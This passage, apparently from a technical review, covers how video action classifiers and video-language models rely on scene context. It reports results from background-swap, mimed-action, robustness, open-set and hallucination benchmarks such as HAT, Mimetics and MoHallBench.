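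TSM classified 37.4% of the SCUBA videos correctly. For 14.6% of all the SCUBA videos, it also classified the frozen frame correctly, so nearly two-fifths of its correct answers didn't require any movement.

Some of those may be due to pose rather than clothing or equipment. A photograph of someone upside down with their legs apart is decent evidence of a cartwheel, and the pose is part of the action. SCUFO can't distinguish reliance on pose from reliance on clothing. Li and colleagues came somewhat closer with a further test, in which they pasted a motionless person from another video into every frame of a SCUBA clip, so that the frozen figure suggested one action while the moving one performed another. On HMDB51, a smaller collection, this lowered Swin-T's accuracy by about 5%. The result is consistent with some reliance on appearance, though the extra figure may also have covered or distracted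 from the moving one.

A majority of three online workers confirmed the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics versions of the SCUBA videos. Their task was easier than the classifiers' because they only had to say whether the moving parts showed a named action, not choose among 400 actions.

The UCF101 part of the benchmark removed backgrounds less thoroughly. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) noticed in *ALBAR* that it cut people out with rectangular boxes, which left, for example, a patch of snow around a skier. They replaced the boxes with tight outlines. Swin-T scored 42.3% on the old version and 18.8% on the new one, though these are separate training runs of the same design, and the tighter outlines may also have removed some equipment. The older UCF101 results therefore made classifiers look much less dependent on the setting than they were.

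Fioresi and colleagues also trained Swin-T not to recognise actions from frozen frames, which nearly doubled its contrasted accuracy on HMDB51, from 27.8% to 53.2%. Even then it got 53.5% of the SCUBA videos right, compared with 72.8% of the ordinary ones.

These videos are all composites, but Li and colleagues also tested their classifiers on ARAS, a set of real clips of actions in rare scenes. TSM scored 57.9% and Swin-T 60.2%, about 13 or 14 points below their scores on ordinary Kinetics videos. On SCUBA, their scores fell by more than 30 points. The sets contain different clips, so the comparison is rough, but real unusual settings may well reduce accuracy less than pasted ones. A real clip usually keeps the equipment and some of the familiar surroundings.

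### Actions without their objects

Weinzaepfel and Rogez instead looked for real people performing actions out of context, so their clips have no pasted edges. Their Mimetics test set has 713 YouTube clips of mimed actions from 50 of the Kinetics classes. Some clips show mime artists on stage, and others show people playing party games or soccer players celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl.

The classifier that scored 74.5% on Kinetics scored 8.6% on Mimetics. Some of its errors are easy to trace to objects. One clip shows someone pretending to play the piano on a cloth-covered console table that looks like a massage table, and the classifier labelled the clip as a back massage. Accuracy fell to 4.5% on clips where neither the scene nor any object was relevant to the action.

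These low scores have other causes besides context bias. Mime artists exaggerate their movements, and the classifier was right on only 4.9% of their clips, against 9.8% for other people's. Several of the 400 labels are for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tested a model that used body-pose features instead of the whole picture, and it scored 14.2%. When they trained it on only the 50 classes in Mimetics, its accuracy rose to 25.1%. So part of the difficulty came from the long list of labels, although 25.1% is still poor for clips chosen because a person could recognise them.

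The movements in Mimetics are unnatural and the footage in HAT is artificial, but neither dataset has both problems. Chung and colleagues found that classifiers with a high Swap Human Accuracy also tended to do well on Mimetics, which makes it less likely that either result is just a product of how the videos were made.

### What newer models score

In December 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran both tests on Slow-Only, a classifier from the SlowFast family, and on several newer kinds of model. These were CLIP and SigLIP2, which match pictures with text, and two sizes of InternVL3, an open video-language model released in 2025.

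With all 400 labels available, Slow-Only matched the person in 11.7% of HAT's random swaps and the background in 26.2%, while CLIP matched the person in 4.3% and the background in 15.1%. Over 80% of CLIP's answers matched neither, so its lower background error doesn't mean it is less biased. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each video, so they couldn't use movement. On Mimetics, all three models scored between 4.6% and 6.3%.

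Zhou and colleagues compared these three models with InternVL3 by giving each model the same five options for every swapped clip: the person's action, the action associated with the background, and three wrong actions chosen at random.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Neither | Mimetics, five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% | 46.8% |
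| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% | 66.6% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The video-language models did better than the classifier, but even the larger one chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's. These figures can't be compared with the 400-label results, because a list of five makes both kinds of match much more likely. The comparison also covers only one classifier and one family of video-language models, which differ in size, training data and much else, so it doesn't show that answering in words reduced the bias.

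Zhou and colleagues separately varied the size of InternVL3 and the number of frames it received. Larger versions matched the person more often than smaller ones, but matched the background about as often. More frames improved both scores, probably because they contain more of the movement.

Changing the instructions had only a modest effect on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When asked simply what action was being performed, it chose the background's action in 51.4% of swapped clips. The rate was 53.0% when it was told to judge by the background alone and 47.0% when it was told to use only the person. The best of 20 automatically written prompts lowered the rate to 41.6%.

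The setting matters more for some actions than for others. Zhou and colleagues broke down CLIP's errors by background and found that it labelled 89% of people pasted into a weather studio as presenting the forecast. It labelled none of the people pasted into backgrounds from ballet or clarinet clips as doing those actions. People can play the clarinet almost anywhere, so the background is little help in recognising it. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) found a similar pattern using computer-rendered people instead of people cut out of videos. It placed each action in a park, a plaza and a stadium and tested five models. Accuracy barely changed between settings for jogging and cartwheels but changed a lot for golf and celebrating. Models were more likely to predict "golf" in the autumn park, whatever the figure was doing.

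Classifiers can rely on the setting even for actions that depend on the order of events. Kobayashi and colleagues tested TimeSformer, a classifier from 2021, on 32 Kinetics actions that earlier researchers had selected because people needed to see the frames in the right order to recognise them. TimeSformer kept 77% of its accuracy when the people in the videos were erased. A model that has learned which settings go with which labels can identify such an action from its setting, even if a person would struggle to recognise it from shuffled frames.

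### Is it a mistake to use the setting?

The obvious defence of these classifiers is that a pool is evidence of swimming, and most researchers in this area accept that it is. Li and colleagues call static cues valuable, and Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is limited by its assumption that no static information should be useful.

Removing context can make a classifier much less accurate on ordinary videos. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on 50 actions with everything except the person blacked out. Its Swap Background Error fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos of those actions fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Missing objects and errors in outlining the people probably caused some of that drop in accuracy. As an example, Zhou and colleagues note that a swimmer's movements may be hard to tell from similar ones without the water.

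Context seems to help most when a model is poor at recognising the movement itself. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, recorded actors miming, transferred their movements to an animated figure and placed it in front of different backgrounds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, chose the right action from four options in 52.3% of clips with a blank background. Its score rose to 68.6% with a fitting background, such as a basketball court for a mimed basketball shot, and fell to 37.2% with a misleading one. People scored at least 98.5% in all three conditions because they could recognise the action from the movement alone.

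A clip of a violinist pasted onto an ice rink can test whether a model relies more on the setting or the movement. In ordinary footage, both point to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them produced it. In the edited clip, they point to different labels. If the model outputs "ice skating", the rink influenced the answer more than the person did. The test is useful even though nobody will ever upload such a clip and failing on it has no practical consequences in itself.

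This is also why Swap Background Error is the more convincing of the two swap scores. A person with no violin arguably isn't playing the violin, so missing that label may not be a mistake. It's much harder to argue that a person pasted onto a rink is ice skating. The best remaining defence is that a classifier must always pick a label from its list, so ice skating may be a reasonable guess when the pasted figure is too small or blurred to interpret. HAT partly guards against this by using only people who fill at least 5% of every frame.

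The harm from relying on the setting depends on how often the setting is misleading. The SlowFast version with the same-action control scored 78.1% on ordinary videos and 18.2% on random swaps. If 1% of the clips it processed in use were as misleading as those swaps, its overall accuracy would be 77.5%, a drop few people would notice. If 30% were, its accuracy would be 60.1%. The ordinary test score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the size of the drop.

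For some tasks, the setting cannot help identify the action, even when it is an ordinary one. A camera above a pool, for example, might have to distinguish swimming from drowning. Both happen in the pool, so a classifier that has learned "pool means swimming" will mistake drowning for swimming.

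## Does robustness to noise, new cameras and new places extend to unusual events?

Most robustness research studies changes that alter how a video looks but not its correct label. For a camera above a pool, these include rain, a move to a different corner, and a pool with different tiles. The evidence suggests that handling such changes well does not prepare a model for unusual events. This evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have tested the same models on both degraded footage and events that conflict with expectations.

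### What the usual tests change

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, altered test videos from four datasets in 18 ways, each at five levels of severity. They added the kinds of noise caused by dim light or transmission errors, and the kinds of blur caused by camera shake, zooming or loss of focus. They also compressed, rotated and shifted the videos, and changed their timing by skipping, reversing, shuffling or freezing frames.

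Each clip exists with and without the damage, so any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. Schiappa and colleagues also ran a second test on real footage, which is less controlled. They collected 4,708 clips of familiar actions under 63 kinds of natural variation, such as a marching band in unusual lighting or a basketball dunk from an unusual viewpoint.

Other tests change the camera, the actor or the place. Sarkar and colleagues tested shifts from third-person footage to surveillance cameras and cameras worn by the actor, and from people to animals and video-game characters. They also tested source shift, in which the actions stay the same but the clips come from another dataset, collected and labelled differently. In *EV-CLIP*, Jon, Jin and Kim (2026) included videos shot in the dark and noted that low light can make quite different actions look alike to a model.

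### Absolute and relative robustness

Schiappa and colleagues score a model by comparing its accuracy on clean videos, A_c, with its accuracy on altered ones, A_p:

Absolute robustness = 1 − (A_c − A_p) / 100

Relative robustness = 1 − (A_c − A_p) / A_c

The two measures can rank models differently, as they do for v-Supervised and v-MAE on Sarkar and colleagues' surveillance test. v-Supervised learned only from labelled videos, while v-MAE first learned to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos.

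| Model | Ordinary footage | Surveillance footage | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-Supervised | 43.4 | 24.5 | 1 − 18.9/100 = 0.811 | 1 − 18.9/43.4 = 0.565 |
| v-MAE | 48.6 | 29.1 | 1 − 19.5/100 = 0.805 | 1 − 19.5/48.6 = 0.599 |

The supervised model lost slightly fewer points, so its absolute robustness is higher. But v-MAE has higher relative robustness because it started with a higher score and kept a larger share of it. Even a weak model can have high absolute robustness, since one that falls from 5% to zero still scores 0.95. Anyone choosing between these two models would probably care more that v-MAE did better on both kinds of footage.

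Relative robustness simplifies to A_p / A_c, the share of the original accuracy that remains after the video is altered. Chung and colleagues' Background-Only Ratio has the same form, but its test erases the people, so a high value is a bad sign. A high ratio is a good sign only if the altered video still shows the action.

### Noise, blur and shuffled frames

Schiappa and colleagues tested four convolutional networks, which build up features from neighbouring pixels and frames, and two transformers, which can relate distant parts of a clip directly. On Kinetics, the transformers averaged 0.88 and 0.91 in relative robustness, and the convolutional networks averaged between 0.78 and 0.80. The gap was widest for noise, where the convolutional network SlowFast scored 0.53 and the transformer MViT scored 0.91. Pretraining on Kinetics made models more robust on two smaller datasets and helped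 transformers more. Size mattered less, as X3D matched the robustness of the other convolutional networks with about a ninth of their parameters.

The ranking was less clear on the natural variations. MViT was more robust than a convolutional ResNet50 to hidden actors and changed scenes, but less robust to changes in playback speed and in the actors' ages. After both had trained on artificially damaged clips, the ResNet50 was more robust overall. Neither model performed well, and both designs are now old.

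The results for frame order matter most for unusual events. On Kinetics, all six models kept at least 93% of their accuracy, on average, when the timing changed. That counts as robustness, but it also suggests the models made little use of the order of events. On Something-Something V2 (SSv2), a collection of simple actions with everyday objects, I3D kept only 50% and SlowFast 48%. Many SSv2 actions become different actions when reversed. For example, putting something into a box becomes taking it out. If the test keeps the original label, a model that correctly recognises the reversed action is scored as less robust.

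An earlier study, *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2022), found much the same in models that match videos with captions. The models' relative robustness was 0.88 to 1.03 for changes in timing (a value above 1 means that the model did better on the altered videos), but three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.27 under noise. The researchers concluded that the models attended more to scenes and objects than to motion.

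Newer vision-language models seem to handle corruption better, at least in still images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) calls them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because such images are common in their training data. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the most harmful corruption for InternVL3.5-8B was severe zoom blur, which lowered its score on a set of exam-style questions by 12.3 points. Zhou and colleagues found that its predecessor, InternVL3-8B, chose the action associated with the background more often than the person's action when backgrounds were swapped. The versions and tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that a model family can tolerate blur fairly well and still rely heavily on the setting.

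### Does one method win under every shift?

Sarkar and colleagues compared seven ways of training the same video encoder, using 17 pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. One method used labels, and the other six were self-supervised, which means they learned from unlabelled video. Two of these, v-SimCLR and v-MoCo, are contrastive. They learn to give similar features to clips from the same video and different features to clips from different videos. v-BYOL, v-SimSiam and v-DINO learn only from pairs of clips from the same video, while v-MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of a video.

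The table gives scores on some of the shifted sets after fine-tuning, in which the whole encoder trains further on ordinary labelled videos.

| Method | Mimed actions, 50 classes | First-person view | Surveillance | Game characters from above | Animals | UCF101 to HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v-Supervised | 19.0 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 44.3 | 69.6 | 56.3 |
| v-SimCLR | 19.1 | 15.6 | 28.0 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 53.7 |
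| v-MoCo | 20.5 | 16.1 | 27.6 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 55.7 |
| v-BYOL | 21.1 | 15.1 | 24.7 | 56.2 | 71.4 | 59.4 |
| v-SimSiam | 19.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 53.6 | 71.4 | 50.6 |
| v-DINO | 19.0 | 13.7 | 24.2 | 50.3 | 71.4 | 51.4 |
| v-MAE | 26.0 | 14.2 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 55.3 |

Four different methods come first in at least one column. Gaps of less than a point may not be meaningful, but v-MAE leads clearly on mimed actions and comes only fourth on first-person video. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to what each method learns. Mimed actions give the model few cues other than movement, and v-MAE distinguished the movements of toys well in a separate test. Contrastive training teaches the encoder to represent clips from different moments of a video similarly, which helps with a new viewpoint but discourages the encoder from representing change over time.

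The methods also agreed with each other much less on mimes. Agreement between any two methods, whether or not their answers were right, was 0.83 to 0.89 on ordinary videos of the 50 actions and 0.42 to 0.62 on the mimed versions. Similar behaviour on ordinary footage is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave similarly once the context is gone.

### New species and new places

More recent work shows the same unevenness. In *Diffusion-Based Action Recognition Generalizes to Untrained Domains*, Guimarães, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a classifier, ActionDiff, on Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator that works by removing noise step by step. They passed each clip through the frozen generator once, took the features from a middle layer, and trained a small transformer to label them. They set the generator to step 20 of the usual 30, whereas most such methods use a step near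 the end. Earlier steps put more weight on coarse shapes and less on fine detail, and the researchers found that they helped on shifted data.

| Features | Unseen species (accuracy) | Third- to first-person (mean average precision) | UCF101 to HMDB51 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionDiff | 51.49 | 30.2 | 77.6 |
| Its image-only version | 41.96 | 29.4 | 76.5 |
| V-JEPA | 51.40 | 17.3 | 51.75 |
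| VideoMAEv2 | 37.25 | 15.3 | 23.8 |

V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video, ties with ActionDiff on unseen species but is far behind on the changes of viewpoint and source. (The paper's text gives ActionDiff 50.53% on unseen species, which would put V-JEPA slightly ahead.) The image-only version, which processes each frame separately, comes within about a point of ActionDiff on the viewpoint and source tests, so those tests apparently require very little understanding of movement. A good score on them is weak evidence that a model would detect a foot passing beside a ball.

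Transfer between species also depended on how often each species performed each action. ActionDiff trained on waterfowl did better on fish than on other birds, because waterfowl and fish both swim a lot. Across pairs of animal types, accuracy correlated at 0.74 with how similar their action frequencies were. The classifier beat a rule that always gave the most common training action, so it had learned more than base rates. But a test is easy for a model with strong learned expectations if the familiar actions remain common.

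For new places, Vaseqi and Clark grouped 20,096 first-person clips from eight locations into nine categories, trained on seven locations and tested on the eighth. They also gave each location a covariate-shift score. To calculate it, they sort the features of all clips into clusters and replace each clip by the centre of its cluster. The average of these centres for a location is its prototype. The score is the mean distance from that prototype to the other seven, μ, plus twice the standard deviation of those distances, σ:

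Domain shift score = μ + 2σ

India scores 6.30 + 2 × 0.24 = 6.78, and a Facebook Reality Labs office scores 1.72 + 2 × 2.09 = 5.90. The other six locations score between 5.25 and 5.55.

Vaseqi and Clark call the score an effective predictor of difficulty, but their results support this only loosely. Their baseline, MLP-Lite, was least accurate in the office (36.16%), not in India (45.83%). Over the eight locations, the correlation between score and accuracy works out at about −0.54, which could easily be chance with so few points. The formula may partly explain the weak support. Every location except India has a small mean distance and a standard deviation of about 2, as one would expect if each were close to the other six and very far from India. Their scores would then mostly reflect their distance from India.

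MLP-Lite is a two-layer network that uses ready-made SlowFast features from the beginning, middle and end of each clip. It averaged 54.02%, close to the 55.68% of CIR, a specialised method that also trains on text descriptions. In the office, it scored 36.16% against CIR's 25.74%. So a simple model can perform about as well in new places as a complicated one. But the categories, such as gardening and food preparation, are broad, and a model can often identify them from the surroundings.

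A score of this kind would also fail to distinguish an ordinary event from a near miss. If two clips from the same kitchen show a falling cup, and a hand catches the cup in only one of them, the clips would have nearly the same features for most of their length. The measured shift would be tiny, although the correct answer changes.

### Can a model reject what it doesn't know?

In open-set recognition, a classifier may answer "unknown" instead of choosing a label from its list. It would be useful if classifiers did this for unusual events. The simplest method is to accept the top label if its score is above a threshold and answer "unknown" otherwise. Raw scores tend to work better than the probabilities calculated from them, because the conversion discards how high the scores were overall. For example, raw scores of 10, 8 and 8 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 1.

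Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SOAR*, used a method in which the network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each of C known classes. If e_j is the evidence for class j, the uncertainty is

u = C / Σ(e_j + 1)

Suppose that a classifier knows swimming, soccer and basketball, and rejects any clip with an uncertainty above 0.5. With no evidence for any class, u is 3/3, or 1, and it rejects the clip. Now it gets a clip of a man scrubbing the tiles of a drained pool. If the pool alone produces 27 units of evidence for swimming, u is 3/(28 + 1 + 1), or 0.1, and the classifier confidently accepts the clip as swimming. A swimmer in a lake might produce only 1.5 units, which gives 3/4.5, or 0.67, and the classifier rejects real swimming as unknown. (The amounts of evidence are invented.)

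Zhai and colleagues found both kinds of error. They trained classifiers on UCF101 and used another collection for the unknown actions. They then divided the test clips into 20 groups by how closely each scene resembled its nearest match in training. The less familiar the scene, the harder it was to tell known actions from unknown ones, while unknown actions were harder to detect in more familiar scenes. For every method, the correlation between scene distance and performance was above 0.7. This pattern is what context bias would produce, though clips with similar scenes may also resemble each other in other ways.

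Unknown actions may be harder to reject when the list of known actions is long. With UCF101's classes as the known ones, Sarkar and colleagues' best fine-tuned encoder reached an AUC of 85.2, where 50 is chance. With the 400 Kinetics classes, the encoders scored between 55.1 and 63.0. They attribute the lower scores to over-confidence caused by the large number of known classes. A longer list also makes an unknown action more likely to resemble a known one.

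They also report that the frozen encoders most accurate on known actions were the worst at rejecting unknown ones. v-MoCo was 84.9% accurate on known actions but had an AUC of only 50.7 for rejecting unknown ones. However, the two figures come from different training runs. In the run that produced the AUC, which trained for recognition and rejection together, v-MoCo's accuracy on known actions was just 32.7%. The low AUC may therefore be due to a failed training run rather than over-confidence.

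Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, found that a plain classifier can be good at rejecting unknown actions when the actions are easy to tell apart. They gave each model one example of each of five actions and tested whether it could detect if a new clip showed one of them. One model, SAFSAR, reached an AUC of 94.6 on UCF101 but only 70.4 on SSv2 and 68.5 on Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives. In Diving48, an unknown dive has the same board, pool and swimsuit as a known one but different twists and somersaults.

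Berti and colleagues' own method subtracts the features of the closest known action from those of the new clip, and a small network uses the difference to predict whether the clip belongs to that action. With one example per action, this raised the AUC to 72.2 on SSv2 and 71.3 on Diving48. With five, the AUC reached 81.6 and 76.6, so some of the difficulty came from having just one example.

A near miss should be harder to reject than an unknown dive. A missed kick has the same run-up, ball and swinging leg as a real one, and may look different in only a few frames. The unknown clips in these studies are ordinary examples of other actions, so training on them is unlikely to teach a model to detect contact. Even a correct rejection only labels the clip as not a kick, without identifying that the foot missed the ball.

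### The closest thing to a joint test

A model could be robust to noise and still fail on unusual events. It should give the same answer when noise is added to a video of a kick, but a different answer for a clean video of a miss, even though the miss may look almost the same as the kick. A classifier that gave every video the same label would have perfect relative robustness and would fail every matched pair. More realistically, a model can compensate for noise by relying on the setting, which stays visible in every frame, but this makes it less accurate when the setting is misleading.

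Sarkar and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they tested the same encoders on both altered frame orders and an unusual kind of video, mimed actions. Fine-tuning made the contrastive encoders, and the three that learn only from similar clips, less robust to reversed, randomly sampled and frozen frames. But it raised their accuracy on mimed actions, from 15.0% to 20.5% for v-MoCo and from 14.4% to 21.1% for v-BYOL. It also raised accuracy on ordinary videos, so the encoders may simply have become better at recognising actions.

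Another result suggests that robustness can extend to unusual events. v-MAE was the steadiest encoder when the researchers reduced images from 112 pixels across to 16, and after fine-tuning it also performed best on mimes. On the rare actions of *RareAct*, such as hammering a watermelon, the seven fine-tuned methods all scored between 9.9 and 11.1, too close together to show whether robustness elsewhere had helped.

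Mimes and rare actions also differ from familiar scenes with an unexpected outcome, so even these comparisons don't answer the main question. Researchers could easily test it directly by taking matched pairs like those of Zhao and colleagues and adding noise or blur to both clips in steps. They could then compare each model's loss of accuracy on the ordinary clips with its pair accuracy on the clean ones. If the models that tolerated noise best also had the highest pair accuracy, developers could use the easier corruption tests as a rough guide to how well models handle both noise and unexpected outcomes. Until someone shows this, a good corruption score is not a reason to trust a model with unusual events.

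## What do video-language models report when an action does not fit its setting or sequence?

An action classifier can only get the action wrong, but a video-language model can also invent a place or an extra step. In one example from *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), existing models were shown a video of people boxing in a library and said they were in a boxing ring. Models also make the opposite error, inferring an action from a place. Given a video of a snow-covered mountain with nobody on it, they described a person skiing or snowboarding.

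Models also report steps that usually follow an action but aren't in the video. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cut a clip of a dive before the diver reached the water. One model description covered the jump, flips and twists correctly, but then added that the diver was "entering the water with minimal splash".

### Unusual places and empty ones

Bae and colleagues built the UNSCENE benchmark to measure the two errors about places. They used it to test their own model, MASH-VLM, which keeps information about setting and movement separate. UNSCENE has 1,320 YouTube videos that last about 18 seconds on average. In 719 of them, someone does something in an unusual place, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court. The other 601 show places with no people.

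GPT-4-turbo generated the wrong options from a written label alone. Given "basketball court", it suggested actions such as dunking and lay-ups. Given "kicking a ball", it suggested places such as a soccer stadium. The researchers picked one suggestion at random, turned it into a question whose correct answer is "no", and paired it with a question about the true label, whose correct answer is "yes". Each unusual video has one pair of questions about the action and one about the place, and each empty scene has one pair about the action, for a total of 4,078 questions. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly.

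A language model that sees only a label is a good source of the stereotypes this test needs, but it can't check whether its suggestions are false. One of its wrong actions for the ball-kicking video was "throwing a ball", which a player could easily do at some point in the clip. In *Dr.V*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) later had GPT-4o write misleading answers for a larger benchmark, but they started from existing questions and answers about each video and had people verify the results.

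The table shows the share of pairs that five earlier models got right.

| Model | Action in an unusual place | Place of an unusual action | Action in an empty scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 5.8% | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| VideoChat | 22.1% | 24.2% | 33.6% |
| Chat-UniVi | 22.5% | 23.4% | 6.7% |
| VideoChat2 | 42.0% | 51.0% | 30.8% |
| ST-LLM | 44.4% | 36.3% | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

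These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Video-ChatGPT scored far below chance, which means it usually gave the same answer to both questions in a pair. The two best models on unusual places did worse on empty scenes, where ST-LLM was no better than guessing.

UNSCENE has no ordinary videos for comparison, such as people boxing in a ring. A model that fails on a video of people boxing in a library may just be bad at recognising boxing, or at answering this kind of question. The background-swap tests of action classifiers include such a comparison.

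### Common, rare and mixed events

*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, does include ordinary videos. It has 711 questions about 400 videos, which fall into three groups. The first shows rare events throughout, such as pedestrians standing in a traffic lane while a car drives along the zebra crossing. The second mixes common and rare events, such as a woman paddling on a board and then falling into the water. The third shows only common events, but the questions name a different common event that doesn't happen. An event counted as rare only if three annotators agreed that it was uncommon.

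| Model | Rare, yes/no | Mixed, yes/no | Common, yes/no | Rare, description | Mixed, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4Video | 11.4% | 67.9% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| VILA | 53.5% | 58.6% | 83.3% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.4% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 49.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 92.8% | 100.0% | 58.7% | 42.0% |

Ten of the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on the rare videos than on the common ones. This is the fairest comparison because the questions in both groups name a plausible event that didn't happen. The videos and questions differ between the groups, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but people answered almost every question correctly.

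Zhang and colleagues write that mixed videos are harder than rare ones. Nine of the eleven models described mixed videos less accurately than rare ones, but all eleven did better on the yes-or-no questions about them. This is probably because one of the standard questions for mixed videos asks whether an accident or anything unexpected happened, and the answer is "yes". Such wording can affect scores a lot. ShareGPT4Video did fairly well on these questions for mixed videos and terribly for the other two groups, as one would expect from a model that says "yes" to nearly everything.

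The descriptions avoid this problem and are much less accurate. GPT-4o rejected the false event in 83.3% of the questions about rare videos, but described the real event correctly in only 58.7% of those videos. (GPT-4o was also the judge of the descriptions.)

### How strongly does a kitchen suggest cooking?

Bae and colleagues used a language model to guess which actions go with which places. Chen and colleagues instead counted these pairings in Charades, a collection of videos of household activities. They built MoHallBench, released in July 2026, partly from these counts. It has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions about human movement.

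The simplest measure of how strongly a scene s suggests an action a is P(a | s), the share of the labelled actions in that scene that are a. This is high for cooking in a kitchen, but it can also be high for holding something, which people do in every room. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the action's share in the scene with P(a), its share everywhere:

PMI(s, a) = log [P(a | s) / P(a)]

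Suppose that a collection has 1,000 labelled actions, 100 of them in kitchens. Cooking occurs 25 times in all, 20 of them in kitchens. Holding something occurs 200 times in all, and also 20 times in kitchens. Each makes up 20 of the 100 kitchen actions, so P(a | s) is 0.20 for both. With natural logarithms, which fit the values that Chen and colleagues publish,

PMI(kitchen, cooking) = log (0.20 / 0.025) = log 8 ≈ 2.08

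PMI(kitchen, holding) = log (0.20 / 0.20) = log 1 = 0

Cooking is eight times as common in these kitchens as in the whole collection, while holding something is no more common there than elsewhere. A negative value would mean the action is rarer in kitchens than elsewhere.

In Charades, cooking has a PMI of 1.84 with kitchens, which means it is about 6.3 times as common there as overall. But it makes up only 3.9% of kitchen actions, because people do many other things in kitchens. Objects can be much more predictive of actions than settings are. For example, sitting makes up 97% of the labelled actions that involve a chair.

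Chen and colleagues asked models whether a clip showed actions that were absent from it but had a high P(a | s) and a positive PMI. Such clips can be ordinary, like one of a kitchen in which nobody is cooking, so this tests models' reliance on learned expectations more than their ability to cope with unusual events.

### Scores on MoHallBench

MoHallBench has three axes. The first, co-occurrence, covers actions that often go with an object, a scene or a neighbouring action. For neighbouring actions, the researchers cut out the expected step, such as closing a refrigerator after opening it. The sequential inference axis covers 11 sports in which one final step nearly always follows, such as landing after a long jump. The similarity axis uses actions with related meanings, such as CPR and the Heimlich manoeuvre, and similar-looking clips from a single source video, only one of which contains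 the action.

Every question comes in two wordings, one asking whether the video shows the action and the other whether it shows "no one" doing it. Chen and colleagues pair a case in which the action occurs with one in which it doesn't, and their main score is the share of pairs in which a model gets both cases right. The table gives averages over the two wordings and over ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. (The published definition of the main score could be read differently, but only this reading fits the published figures.)

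| Test | Action present | Action absent | Both right | Best model, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and action | 81% | 38% | 25% | 37% (Perception-LM) |
| Scene and action | 88% | 53% | 44% | 63% (Perception-LM) |
| Neighbouring actions | 84% | 31% | 22% | 35% (Perception-LM) |
| Sequential inference | 89% | 23% | 13% | 29% (Tarsier2) |
| Similar meaning | 90% | 32% | 26% | 39% (Qwen3-VL) |
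| Similar appearance | 93% | 32% | 27% | 36% (Qwen3-VL) |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | |

The models recognise most actions that appear in a video, but they are bad at rejecting plausible ones that don't. Several of the models are recent, including Qwen3-VL from 2025 and Molmo 2 from 2026. But all are small, and Chen and colleagues tested no commercial models. Scenes caused the fewest errors, perhaps because a room suggests a particular action less strongly than an object does.

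Models do better when the true action is among the options. InternVL3 got both cases right in only 19.9% of the pairs on neighbouring actions, but chose the right action from four options 72.6% of the time. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look reliable even if it would confirm an action that did not happen.

Showing the model more frames doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of frames Qwen3-VL received in the object test from 2 to 128, its accuracy on actions that were present rose from 31.9% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on absent ones fell from 73.8% to 43.9%. With more frames, the model became more likely to report that any plausible action had happened.

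### The missing landing

Sequential inference was the hardest test. Even when the prompt asked only for the sequence of actions and didn't mention the missing step, the ten models described the missing ending as if it had been shown in an average of 49% of the shortened clips.

Tarsier2 had the lowest rate, reporting the missing final step in only 5.7% of its descriptions. But when the researchers asked it directly whether the video showed that step, it answered "yes" for 52.3% of the shortened clips. Naming the step in the question seems to have prompted the error. A yes-or-no test can therefore exaggerate how often a model would report something absent from the video without prompting, although most of the other models had high rates either way.

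These errors are partly excusable because the athletes in the original footage did land. The model's inference is correct about the event and wrong only about what the clip contains. If a ball misses the dominoes, a report that they fell is wrong about the event too. A person who saw the dive cut short might also say that the diver "dived into the pool". Still, anyone using a model to record what a camera captured needs it to distinguish what the clip shows from what it inferred.

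Chen and colleagues removed a step from a familiar sequence, while *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) inserted a clip from one video into another to test whether models misreport events to keep a story coherent. The clip appeared at the start, middle or end of the main video and had high, medium or low similarity to it. Applying these nine combinations to 1,000 videos produced 9,000 versions, averaging 199 seconds in length.

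In one example, a model captioning a resort commercial invented an event to connect two separate scenes. In another, a model left out a shot of a noise meter that interrupted the story of a vacuum-cleaner commercial. The open models invented or misdescribed at least one event in 70% or more of their captions, and nearly every caption left out at least one event from the video.

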